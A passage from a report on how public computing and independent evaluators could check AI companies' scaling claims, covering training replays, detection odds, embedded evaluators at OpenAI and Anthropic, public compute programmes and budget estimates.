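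Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs less computing and works on every stretch of training. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. The checker measures how much the loss on each sampled text fell during the stretch, then compares this with the falls for text kept out of training. Suppose the checker sets a cutoff so that 10 per cent of the held-out texts have smaller falls. If the developer used all the data it listed, far fewer than 10 per cent of the listed texts should be below that cutoff. If 4 per cent are, the developer left out at most 40 per cent of the listed texts (4 divided by 10).

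Measuring the loss on a text takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so testing 1 per cent of the training text at two checkpoints would add about 0.7 per cent to the computing used for the run. Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3 per cent, which would be 5.2 million GPU-hours for Grok 4. They worked with much smaller models, including GPT-2 and Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia model, which is encouraging for frontier models, but they did not test one.

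### How much of the run to replay

Suppose a developer divides a run into equal stretches and a share f of them is false, meaning that the stated data and settings wouldn't produce the saved result. A stretch picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the checker picks k stretches, the probability that all of them are genuine is about (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false stretch is therefore:

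chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The table applies this to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP divided into 10,000 stretches, and assumes that replaying a false stretch always exposes it. The GPU-hours and costs assume the same 35 per cent utilisation and rental price as before.

| | Replay 0.1% (10 stretches) | Replay 1% (100 stretches) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 401,000 | 4.01 million |
| Rental cost | $1.13 million | $11.3 million |
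| Chance of detection if 0.1% of the run is false | 1% | 10% |
| If 1% is false | 10% | 63% |
| If 5% is false | 40% | 99% |
| If 10% is false | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Replaying 0.1 per cent of the run would use less than a third of the largest British award. Replaying 1 per cent would take nearly three such awards, or about a month on all of Isambard-AI. Each stretch can run separately, so the checker needs far fewer than the 186,000 chips of a full repeat. Over 90 days, 186 chips could replay 0.1 per cent of the run and 1,860 could replay 1 per cent.

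A sample this small would still catch a large deception, which is good enough for most scaling claims. Marin openly changed its recipe halfway through training its 32-billion-parameter model. If a developer hid a change like that, its account of half the run would be false, and ten replays would expose it 99.9 per cent of the time. The replays would probably miss a few bad steps in a run of months, but those would hardly affect a scaling law.

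The chance of detection depends on how many stretches the checker replays, so dividing the run into shorter stretches reduces the computing needed. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a run in which 1 per cent of the stretches are false, the checker needs to replay 299 of them. That takes 12 million GPU-hours if the run is divided into 10,000 stretches, but 1.2 million if it is divided into 100,000, which would fit within the largest British award.

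More stretches mean more checkpoints to store. To resume training exactly, a checkpoint usually has to include each parameter and two numbers the optimiser keeps for it, which together take about 12 bytes. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 4.9 terabytes per checkpoint. Saving 10,000 checkpoints would take 49 petabytes, and in a 90-day run that means one every 13 minutes. Saving 100,000 would take ten times the space, with one every 78 seconds. Someone has to request these checkpoints before the run starts, because nobody can replay a stretch if the developer didn't keep the checkpoints for it.

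### Why replay isn't ready for frontier models

Chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Choi and colleagues say that because of this noise, no two training runs end with exactly the same parameters. The checker therefore has to allow some mismatch to avoid rejecting honest developers, but a loose limit will let some false stretches of training pass. A public machine with different chips could increase the mismatch. It would also need at least 61 H100s just to hold one full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B.

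Reinforcement learning complicates checking because the model produces its own training material during training. The developer would have to save the model's attempts at each task as well as the checkpoints. A checker could then replay the updates, but would also have to confirm that each attempt came from the model as it was at that point in training.

The developer must also hand over its data and parameters, which are its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the checker can see them and will keep them safe, and leave checking without seeing them to future work. Cryptographic proofs of the whole training process are possible in principle but far too slow.

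Researchers later found that developers could forge some of the early proofs. Choi and colleagues designed tests that catch the attacks known in 2023, but they don't claim that their methods are provably secure.

Even a perfect replay confirms only what happened in one run. It can show that a model reached a certain loss using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and no hidden data, such as answers copied from a stronger model, but not what the same recipe would have achieved with a tenth of the compute. It would also reproduce a lucky result, since it uses the same starting parameters and data order.

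### Repeating the small runs under supervision

To test the scaling law itself, a checker could repeat the small runs behind it. No frontier company has let outsiders do this, but the procedure is fairly simple. The company would bring its data, code and recipe to a secure facility, where the checker would repeat a random selection of the company's small runs and train a few models at sizes the company didn't report. Only agreed results would leave the facility, such as losses, FLOP counts and the range of forecasts that the data allow.

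Fresh runs test things that a replay can't. If the checker uses new random starting points, a lucky loss will probably not reappear. Runs at additional sizes show whether the published curve also predicts results the company didn't select. The checker can then fit the formula independently and see how much the forecasts vary, as Mlodozeniec and Frei did with published ladders.

Public computing could supply the runs needed for a check. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the largest run in a similar series would use 5 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as the largest Delphi run, and take 40,000 GPU-hours. A series of 81 runs, spaced like Delphi's, would take around 800,000 GPU-hours. The checker could also repeat ten of the 81 runs, chosen at random, in about 100,000 GPU-hours. If the company had misreported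 eight of the 81 losses, this sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

The checker wouldn't need the company's whole dataset either. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run with 1/10,000 of the compute uses 1/100 of the tokens, or about 410 billion instead of 41 trillion. A random sample of that size would be enough for the largest of the small runs, and the company would expose much less of its data than in a replay. The company would have to show that the sample has the same mixture as the full dataset.

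Meta would have to supply its data as well as the rest of the recipe. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Those results come from public recipes and very small runs, so the balance inside a company may differ. But if Meta supplied Muse Spark's architecture without its data, a checker might find only a small part of the tenfold saving that Meta claims and wouldn't know why. With both, the checker could train one ladder with the new recipe and another with Llama 4 Maverick's. Two ladders the size of Delphi's would take at most 40,000 GPU-hours.

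The last step is to compare the forecast with the large run. If the company lends the finished model as it was before any reinforcement learning, the checker can measure its loss directly. Measuring it on 10 million tokens of text takes about seven GPU-hours for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The checker can use text written after training ended, which the company can't have trained on, and measure the small models on the same text. The checker then only has to confirm the large run's history, which can be done with a replay.

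The company could host all this on its own chips at no cost to the public, but the checker would then have to trust the company's software to report what the chips did. On a public machine, the checker controls the software, but the company has to let its data leave its own facilities.

### The September pledges

Some AI companies plan to give outsiders access, though for purposes other than checking scaling claims. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff.

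Anthropic gave this access first to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls information about compute and training commercially sensitive, and says evaluators will see sensitive material and share their conclusions. METR might therefore be able to check a scaling claim but not fully explain its conclusion in public.

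OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive material including checkpoints, source code and training data. A replay needs all three, but OpenAI decides access according to each group's task, and none of the tasks is to test a scaling law.

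| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test the systems that monitor its models |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls |
| Transluce | Review the company's internal tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training |

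METR's task comes closest to repeating the run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample that run's checkpoints and the model's recorded attempts at tasks. To test a scaling claim about reinforcement learning, a checker would need the same records and the compute used at each checkpoint.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot does not provide access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI pays for the computing, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would rule out a public check of a forecast for an unreleased model. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains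 that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Those messages could also matter for a scaling claim, because employees may mention failed runs that don't appear in the official records. OpenAI told the American public radio network NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to compare scaling at several companies.

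### What insiders have already learned

METR was already working on a separate study inside Anthropic when it got its new role there in October. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let them interview staff.

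METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Outsiders couldn't have reached that conclusion with any amount of public computing, because it depends on knowing how much compute Anthropic used for models nobody else has seen.

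However, readers can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. METR's conclusion is still better evidence than a statement from Anthropic, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on data that METR calls open to several interpretations.

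OpenAI has instead published some of its losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of OpenAI's models before later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

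The graph shows loss by date, so it is weaker evidence against fading returns than it looks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data and asks for the same graph plotted against training FLOP. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better recipes. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. This could produce the same sudden drop without any change in the company's scaling law. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

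Comparing models across companies is also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model's total loss on a passage is 80 over 100 tokens, its average loss is 0.80 per token. Another model with the same total over 80 longer tokens averages 1.00, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem with its model MAI-2 by using the same tokens as OpenAI and, with permission, OpenAI's held-out set. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819. An embedded evaluator could remeasure OpenAI's own 13 models in a few hours and add each model's FLOP to the results, though OpenAI would have to agree to publish the FLOP.

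### Which claims each check settles

| Check | Fit claim | Forecast claim | Returns claim | Capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the large run | Leaves it open | Confirms the run's compute and whether the recipe stayed fixed | Confirms one point on the trend | Confirms which compute and data produced the model, but not what a larger one could do |
| Supervised repeat of the small runs | Settles it for the sizes tested | Tests the inputs, and the outcome too if the checker measures the large model's loss | Tests the trend below frontier scale | Says little while small models score no better than guessing |
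| Evaluator with full training records | Shows whether the company left out runs, if the records are complete | Can confirm that the company made the forecast before the run | Can compare loss with compute across the company's models | Can test unreleased models |

An evaluator inside a company could make forecast claims much more credible at almost no cost. Before a large run, the company would give the evaluator its forecast and the margin of error it accepts. When the run ended, the evaluator would publish the forecast and the result, or at least whether the result fell within the margin. METR has already seen Anthropic's forecasts for future models, though as background for its study of research speed. If the evaluator recorded every forecast, including those for models the company never released, readers would also learn how often the company had been wrong.

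## Who decides what public computing is used for, and are its users independent?

Governments and research funders decide what public computing is for, and in 2026 they mainly want scientific discoveries. A team testing a scaling claim could apply in Britain or the United States and probably get enough computing time for a small scaling ladder. It would have to compete with fusion and medical research for anything much larger. In the United States, companies including OpenAI and Microsoft also donate some of the computing available to researchers, often with conditions.

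### Where a scaling test fits in Britain's rules

*AI open access call* lists six priority areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". Only the last obviously fits a study of language models. It includes new algorithms and software tools, so a team could present a scaling study as a way to plan the training of scientific models. An earlier call, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), described that area more narrowly, as developing AI models and virtual systems for automated scientific discovery.

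Each applicant to the 2026 call had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline became ineligible for an award. The criteria covered fit with the priority areas, ambition and novelty, previous use of GPUs, the need for more of them, and ethics. A team proposing a scaling test would easily show that it needed a large machine. Its proposal would score lower on fit with the priority areas, and the team might struggle to show novelty if it was repeating published work. The reviewers could include fusion physicists and cancer researchers with no particular interest in whether Meta's claims are true.

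UKRI then sorts proposals into three tiers. Those in the top tier have priority, with a partial lottery if there aren't enough hours, and some in the middle tier may also get time by lottery. UKRI and government officials make the final decision.

A small request with a scientific purpose would probably have the best chance of approval. Delphi's 81 small runs would take at most 20,000 GPU-hours, well below the call's minimum request of 50,000. A team could train one ladder on ordinary text and another on protein sequences, then test whether the same forecasting method works for both. The maximum award of 1.4 million hours would be much harder to justify.

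Winners don't fully control when they can train. A team would have to keep about 320 chips busy day and night to use 1.4 million chip-hours in six months. The government can also pause a project's access to make way for "urgent national requirements". The team could resume training from a checkpoint but might miss a regulator's deadline for the result.

Isambard-AI has supported work far from these priorities. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used it to study pretraining on historical text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) used it to study an unconventional training method, and thanks a reader, Andreas Kirsch, for spotting a scaling law in the results. That paper appeared the same month the 2025 call opened, so its computing must have come through another route. A scaling test that needs few enough hours might also do better through a general route.

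### How NAIRR's priorities have changed

NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, suited independent testing much better than NAIRR's current rules do. The NAIRR Pilot instructions put safe, secure and trustworthy AI first, including "testing, evaluating, verifying, and validating AI systems". By May 2024, AI safety and reliability shared one of 13 focus areas with security and privacy, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*.

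| Call | Priorities | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 6 months |
| From May 2024 | 13 areas, from open-source models to cancer treatment | 12 months |
| January 2026 | Six areas, including scientific discovery, trust in AI, simulation, sensitive data and open-source AI | 12 months |

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the January 2026 rules. A scaling test would now fit best under the focus area of open-source tools, models and methods, because a public ladder produces models and data that others can use. The six criteria are alignment with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, experience and a well-justified estimate of the computing required. Novelty isn't one of them, so a team that wants to repeat earlier work has a better prospect with NAIRR than with the British call.

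Experience is the harder requirement. Dahan and colleagues list not showing experience at a similar scale as a common mistake in proposals. A new team can first apply for a start-up award of up to three months and should get a review within two weeks. A full award takes up to three months to decide and another one to three weeks to set up.

NAIRR also requires researchers to make their results openly available. This suits a public ladder, but not a supervised repeat of a company's small runs, because the recipe would have to stay secret. NAIRR Secure, a separate part of the programme, supports research on controlled-access data. NSF lists company contributions to it, but they are mostly for health research, so a company's training recipe would be an unusual addition.

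### Scaling research on public machines

DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* describes NAIRR's first awards, on subjects ranging from the safety and security of language models to permafrost, aquatic science and farm pests. The descriptions are too general to show whether any of the 35 teams trained a scaling ladder.

Acknowledgements in research papers give clearer examples, mostly from Europe. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which studies how training data affects scaling laws, used a publicly funded computing cluster in Tübingen, Germany. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) acknowledges the computing programme of the German state of Baden-Württemberg and computing time from the Dutch national programme. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) used Switzerland's Alps machine, but it also had grants from Nvidia and Google,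 and it calls hardware support from the cloud company DataCrunch (also known as Verda) "essential".

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, the Stanford study of Delphi's test scores, acknowledges US public grants from NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, but its computing came from Google's TPU Research Cloud and the Marin project. The four papers show that public programmes will support scaling research, at least when it deals with scaling in general and not with one company's claim, but they are too few to show how common each arrangement is.

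### What companies attach to their donations

NSF counts 28 partners outside government that have contributed to NAIRR. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* names some that contributed resources for specific uses. Microsoft later offered more computing through a "deep partnership", according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025).

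| Company | Offer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for using its models | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Research related to climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | On its larger clusters, preference for projects that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy |
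| Microsoft, deep partnership | Up to $3.5 million in credits for each of up to three projects | Particular interest in drugs, materials and chip design; researchers publish results and give interviews |
| Nvidia | $24 million in cloud computing | At least four servers for at least a month |

The OpenAI and Anthropic gifts let researchers study finished models but not train a ladder of models. Microsoft's deep partnership could support a large ladder. At the H100 index price, $3.5 million would buy about 1.2 million GPU-hours, close to the largest British award. Microsoft welcomed proposals on subjects other than drug discovery, but an applicant proposing a scaling test would have been asking a company that makes scaling claims to choose that test over drug discovery.

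Nvidia's offer put fewer limits on what researchers could study. FedTech (2024) puts the offer at 1,000 node-months, or about 5.8 million GPU-hours if each node has eight GPUs. The minimum share Nvidia describes, four nodes for a month, is about 23,000 GPU-hours. If the chips were H100s, that would be enough to train Delphi's 81 small models, but the largest model would need more than three times as much.

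Donated computing can also become unavailable. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". They also listed 1,360 H100-class chips on five federally supported machines. DeltaAI, one of the five, could train the largest Delphi model in about a week if nobody else used it.

Every organisation that supplies computing has representatives on the committee that matches successful projects with machines. Applicants who ask only for government-funded computing can request that companies not see their proposals. A team testing an OpenAI forecast should probably make this request, although NAIRR later publishes project leaders' names and details of their awards.

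These arrangements give companies opportunities to influence research, but they aren't evidence that any company has blocked an unwelcome result. It is easier to show that they limit what researchers can study. For example, a researcher can't use Anthropic's climate offer to test Anthropic's scaling claims, however independent the reviewers are.

### Does a national resource strengthen the largest companies?

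Critics warned about dependence on large technology companies before NAIRR existed. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study technology's effects on society, urged the NAIRR Task Force to recommend against building shared computing at all. They argued that no institution independent of these companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term, so the government would rent it from the companies whose power it wanted to balance.

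The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also objected that cloud companies supply the software and working environment, which influence the questions researchers ask. They expected the extra money and dependence to make it harder to regulate the companies. They wanted the government to fund scholarships and research on AI in fields such as law, history and anthropology, much of which needs little computing. AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical after the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

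Four Stanford University advocates of a national resource replied in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* that a few companies already dominated AI research and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. They proposed paying for commercial cloud credits at first while the government built its own machines. They added that many universities had found cloud services three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems.

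But Stanford's own institute was divided on public machines. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society quote John Etchemendy, the institute's director at the time, as saying that a supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years". A fixed machine does fall behind the frontier quickly, but it can still run small scaling ladders for years, and its owner doesn't need a company's permission to use it.

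The critics were right about the pilot's reliance on donations but too pessimistic about public machines. In CSET's 2024 count, most of the pilot's capacity came from Summit, a government machine. Britain and Switzerland have since given researchers time on public machines with thousands of modern chips. Governments still buy most of those chips from Nvidia, which benefits if training runs keep getting larger. But a company has much less control over a machine it has sold than over one it rents out by the hour. Europe's planned gigafactories, which private groups will own and run, are closer to what the critics feared.

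The critics' focus on regulation also makes sense for scaling claims, because a rule that made developers disclose their small runs and the FLOP of each would let outsiders reanalyse forecasts with hardly any computing. Public computing would still be needed to check whether the disclosed losses were correct.

Public ownership also leaves researchers dependent on the government of the day. Government Executive reports that NSF began terminating some grants in April 2025, after reviewers from the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some were for research on deepfake detection and other AI topics. A team testing the claims of companies that a government wants to support could face similar pressure, even if it used a machine with no corporate partners.

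### When an award isn't enough

Winning access doesn't guarantee that a researcher can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines 15 programmes that offer academics AI models or computing, and analyses the 10 that met its criteria on 19 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them, and NAIRR was the only one run by a public agency.

Nine of the ten programs stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last. Seven reported no measure of how recipients used their awards or what they achieved. For eight or nine, the public terms didn't clearly show that researchers could use an award without further action by their institution.

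The range of eight to nine comes from two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents, and the readings often disagreed on that question. The sample is small, and the coding covers only the public pages that Lavinda saved. For NAIRR, both readings recorded no stated duration, although the call text gives a 12-month limit. The results are therefore better evidence about how clearly programmes describe their terms than about the terms themselves.

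Lavinda also followed one award at an American university, where she led the project. Her research group had won 25 places on a company's AI service, but university policy required her to contact the IT department before using even free AI products. Eighteen days after her request, she had received an automated ticket but no decision. One case can't show how common such delays are, but a few weeks matter more when an award lasts only three or six months. If programmes reported how long recipients took to start work, applicants could plan for the delay.

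### How computing affects who publishes

Most academic AI research uses very few chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose AI models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Only papers on pretraining, 13 per cent of the total, used significantly more than others.

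Four GPUs are far too few for a ladder like Delphi's. Even if they were H100s, training Delphi's largest model would take more than two years. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days, in which four H100s could supply at most about 12,000 GPU-hours. That would be enough for a small ladder but only about 15 per cent of the largest Delphi run.

Academics still publish many papers. In the study, 4,851 papers had senior authors at academic institutions, and 1,425 had senior authors in industry. Institutions with more total computing speed tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, but the number of GPUs alone was only modestly related to citations. Papers that one conference rejected used somewhat less computing than those it accepted, though the two groups overlapped heavily.

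These correlations don't prove that more chips would make an academic more successful, because rich institutions also have better-known researchers and larger networks. A study of published papers also misses experiments that nobody attempted for lack of computing. Researchers who choose questions that suit four GPUs may publish successfully without having enough computing to test a scaling law.

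The data also has large gaps. Hao and colleagues found that only about 17 per cent of papers gave the number of GPUs, so they surveyed 229 lead authors to fill in some of the missing figures. Among the 140 papers with both published and survey figures, 46 per cent of authors said they had used more GPUs than their papers stated, sometimes for experiments the papers left out. An outsider who plans a budget from published figures could therefore request far too little computing.

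Public money already supports much of this work. Among papers for which the study could identify a type of funder, about 85 per cent had government support and 29 per cent had corporate support, with many having both. The study couldn't identify a funder for most papers, so these shares may not apply to them.

### Who can run a large training job

A large award is only useful to a team that can keep hundreds of chips working together, and companies publish little about how to do that. Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* that practical advice on large training runs is scarce. They work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so even researchers at a well-equipped institution have trouble finding such advice.

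Universities also struggle to keep experienced people. The Stanford advocates wrote in The Hill that new AI PhDs had been as likely to enter academia as industry a decade earlier, but were now twice as likely to join industry. Marin completed its 32-billion-parameter run with only one full-time engineer. A public project may therefore not need a large staff, but an engineer who can do that work may be hard to replace.

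Some programmes offer researchers help. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a separate grant to help researchers use their awards on Nvidia's cloud, according to UC San Diego. Nvidia also provided technical support, and Microsoft lets researchers apply to work with its own scientists. This help can save an inexperienced team months, but a team testing a Microsoft claim would need help from someone else.

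Skilled staff can also pay for themselves. The Swiss Apertus run reached 20 per cent utilisation. At that rate, a team would need all 1.4 million hours of the largest British award to do work that would take 800,000 hours at 35 per cent. Renting the extra 600,000 hours at the H100 index price would cost about $1.7 million, enough to pay almost five technical employees for a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. The British award includes no money for staff, so a team without an experienced engineer would have to find the salary elsewhere or accept the lower utilisation.

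## What would a public budget for testing frontier claims have to buy?

A public team with $10 million for computing could train a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. It could also repeat the small runs behind a company's forecast, if the company shared its recipe. With $1 billion, the team still couldn't quite afford to repeat Grok 4's training run. A machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory could repeat that run in about six weeks if it did nothing else, but Argonne wants private investors to pay for most of the machine, and the investors will probably want computing time in return.

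### Four budgets

The table assumes that the team rents H100s at $2.82 an hour, trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation and spends the whole budget on chips. Half the money goes to the largest run, and the rest pays for the ladder of smaller runs, the search for good settings and failed runs. The table also assumes that the hourly price stays the same however many chips the team rents, which is doubtful for the two larger budgets. The extrapolation factor is for predicting a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, from a fit that includes the team's largest run.

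| Budget | GPU-hours | Largest run (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute | Extrapolation factor | Checks it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 355,000 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 0.04% | 2,260 | Own ladder, and a sample of a developer's small runs |
| $10 million | 3.5 million | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% | 226 | Own ladder, and all of a developer's small runs |
| $100 million | 35 million | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 23 | The same, plus a full repeat of GPT-4 |
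| $1 billion | 355 million | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 44% | 2.3 | The same, but still no full repeat of Grok 4 |

Reanalysis needs almost no chips, so every budget covers it. Re-runs and full repeats also need the developer's recipe, which none of these budgets can buy. A single run using the entire $1 billion would reach 88 per cent of Grok 4's compute.

A test with a $1 million computing budget would need about another $1 million for staff. The largest run would use only 82 H100s for 90 days, but three engineers would cost $350,000 each for a year, by IFP's estimate. Repeating ten small runs, chosen at random from a developer's 81, would take about $282,000 of the computing budget.

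Repeating all 81 would take about $2.3 million of the $10 million budget. The budget's largest run needs about 820 chips for 90 days, or 15 per cent of Isambard-AI's chips. The full $10 million buys about four times the computing that CSET counted in NAIRR's 2024 awards. Replaying 1 per cent of a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $11.3 million, slightly more than the budget.

Larger budgets reduce how far a team must extrapolate. Delphi's loss forecast held over a factor of 333, and $10 million is the smallest of the four budgets that stays within that range. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that forecasts of test scores became unreliable beyond a factor of about 100, and staying within that limit takes $100 million. But the factors in the table are for a 2025 model. If the largest run has kept to the fivefold annual trend, it has now reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and every factor is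 eight times larger. The $10 million team would then have to extrapolate 1,800-fold and the $100 million team 181-fold.

Prices and utilisation could make these figures a few times larger or smaller. If the team paid $4.50 an hour, the Nebius list price that Asianet Newsable reported, and managed only the 20 per cent utilisation of the Swiss Apertus run, the largest run on a $10 million budget would be 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The extrapolation factor would then rise to about 630. At $2.10 an hour and 50 per cent utilisation, the factor would fall to about 120. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Chinese companies' spending in 2024 and 2025, and a public team starting now shouldn't count on the lower half of that range.

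Newer chips wouldn't necessarily provide more computing per dollar. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rental prices of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200 on 28 November. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but costs 3.2 times as much, so repeating Grok 4's training run would cost about $1.7 billion on B200s and $1.2 billion on H100s. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its prices. SemiAnalysis listed a B200 at $3.68 an hour in April, at which it would have done about 75 per cent more training per dollar than an H100. A testing programme therefore needs to be able to choose its chips each time it buys computing.

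### A public machine with 100,000 chips

Owning a machine avoids the rental market. The largest one planned for public research in the United States is Solstice, at Argonne in Illinois. Its 100,000 chips will now be the newer Vera Rubin type instead of Blackwell, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*.

The technology site Wccftech lists a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each Rubin chip. At 35 per cent utilisation, the time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is:

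5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) = 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

| 100,000 chips of this type | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 167 | 293 |
| Blackwell | 73 | 129 |
| Vera Rubin | 41 | 72 |

Ian Buck, a vice president at NVIDIA, gave a much larger figure for Solstice, 5,000 exaFLOPS, and called it five times the TOP500 list combined. That is 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each chip, which is Rubin's peak in 4-bit arithmetic and 12.5 times its 16-bit peak. The TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is a poor guide to training speed. With Buck's figure, the formula would give a time of three days for Solstice to repeat Grok 4's run.

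The 41-day estimate also depends on xAI sharing its recipe. If the team had to find the recipe itself, the whole project would occupy Solstice for six months, assuming the final run took the same share of chip time as MiniMax's final run took of its spending. With OpenAI's share, it would take 14 months. A ladder of 81 small runs, the largest using 1/10,000 of Grok 4's compute, would take Solstice only about two hours.

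### Who would pay for it, and what it would displace

Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, wrote after the first announcement that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be built or what research it was for. Argonne partly answered these questions in July 2026, when it asked companies and universities how to build and finance a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. The centre has the same number of chips and supplier as Solstice, so it is probably the same project.

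Argonne wants to build most of the centre without taxpayers' money. It estimates that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Argonne also asked who might co-fund the centre or reserve some of its capacity. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, describes it as a resource for science, engineering and medicine, which universities and medical centres might access through a consortium. A government that wanted the machine for 41 days would have to negotiate with the investors as well as the scientists.

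If $6 billion paid for the whole machine and it lasted five years, 41 days of use would cost about $136 million, plus electricity and staff. That is roughly an eighth of the cost of renting H100s for the same run. The cost would be higher if $6 billion covers only part of the machine, or if investors charge market prices for their share. Even so, a government that already has access to a machine like this could repeat a frontier run for far less than one that has to rent.

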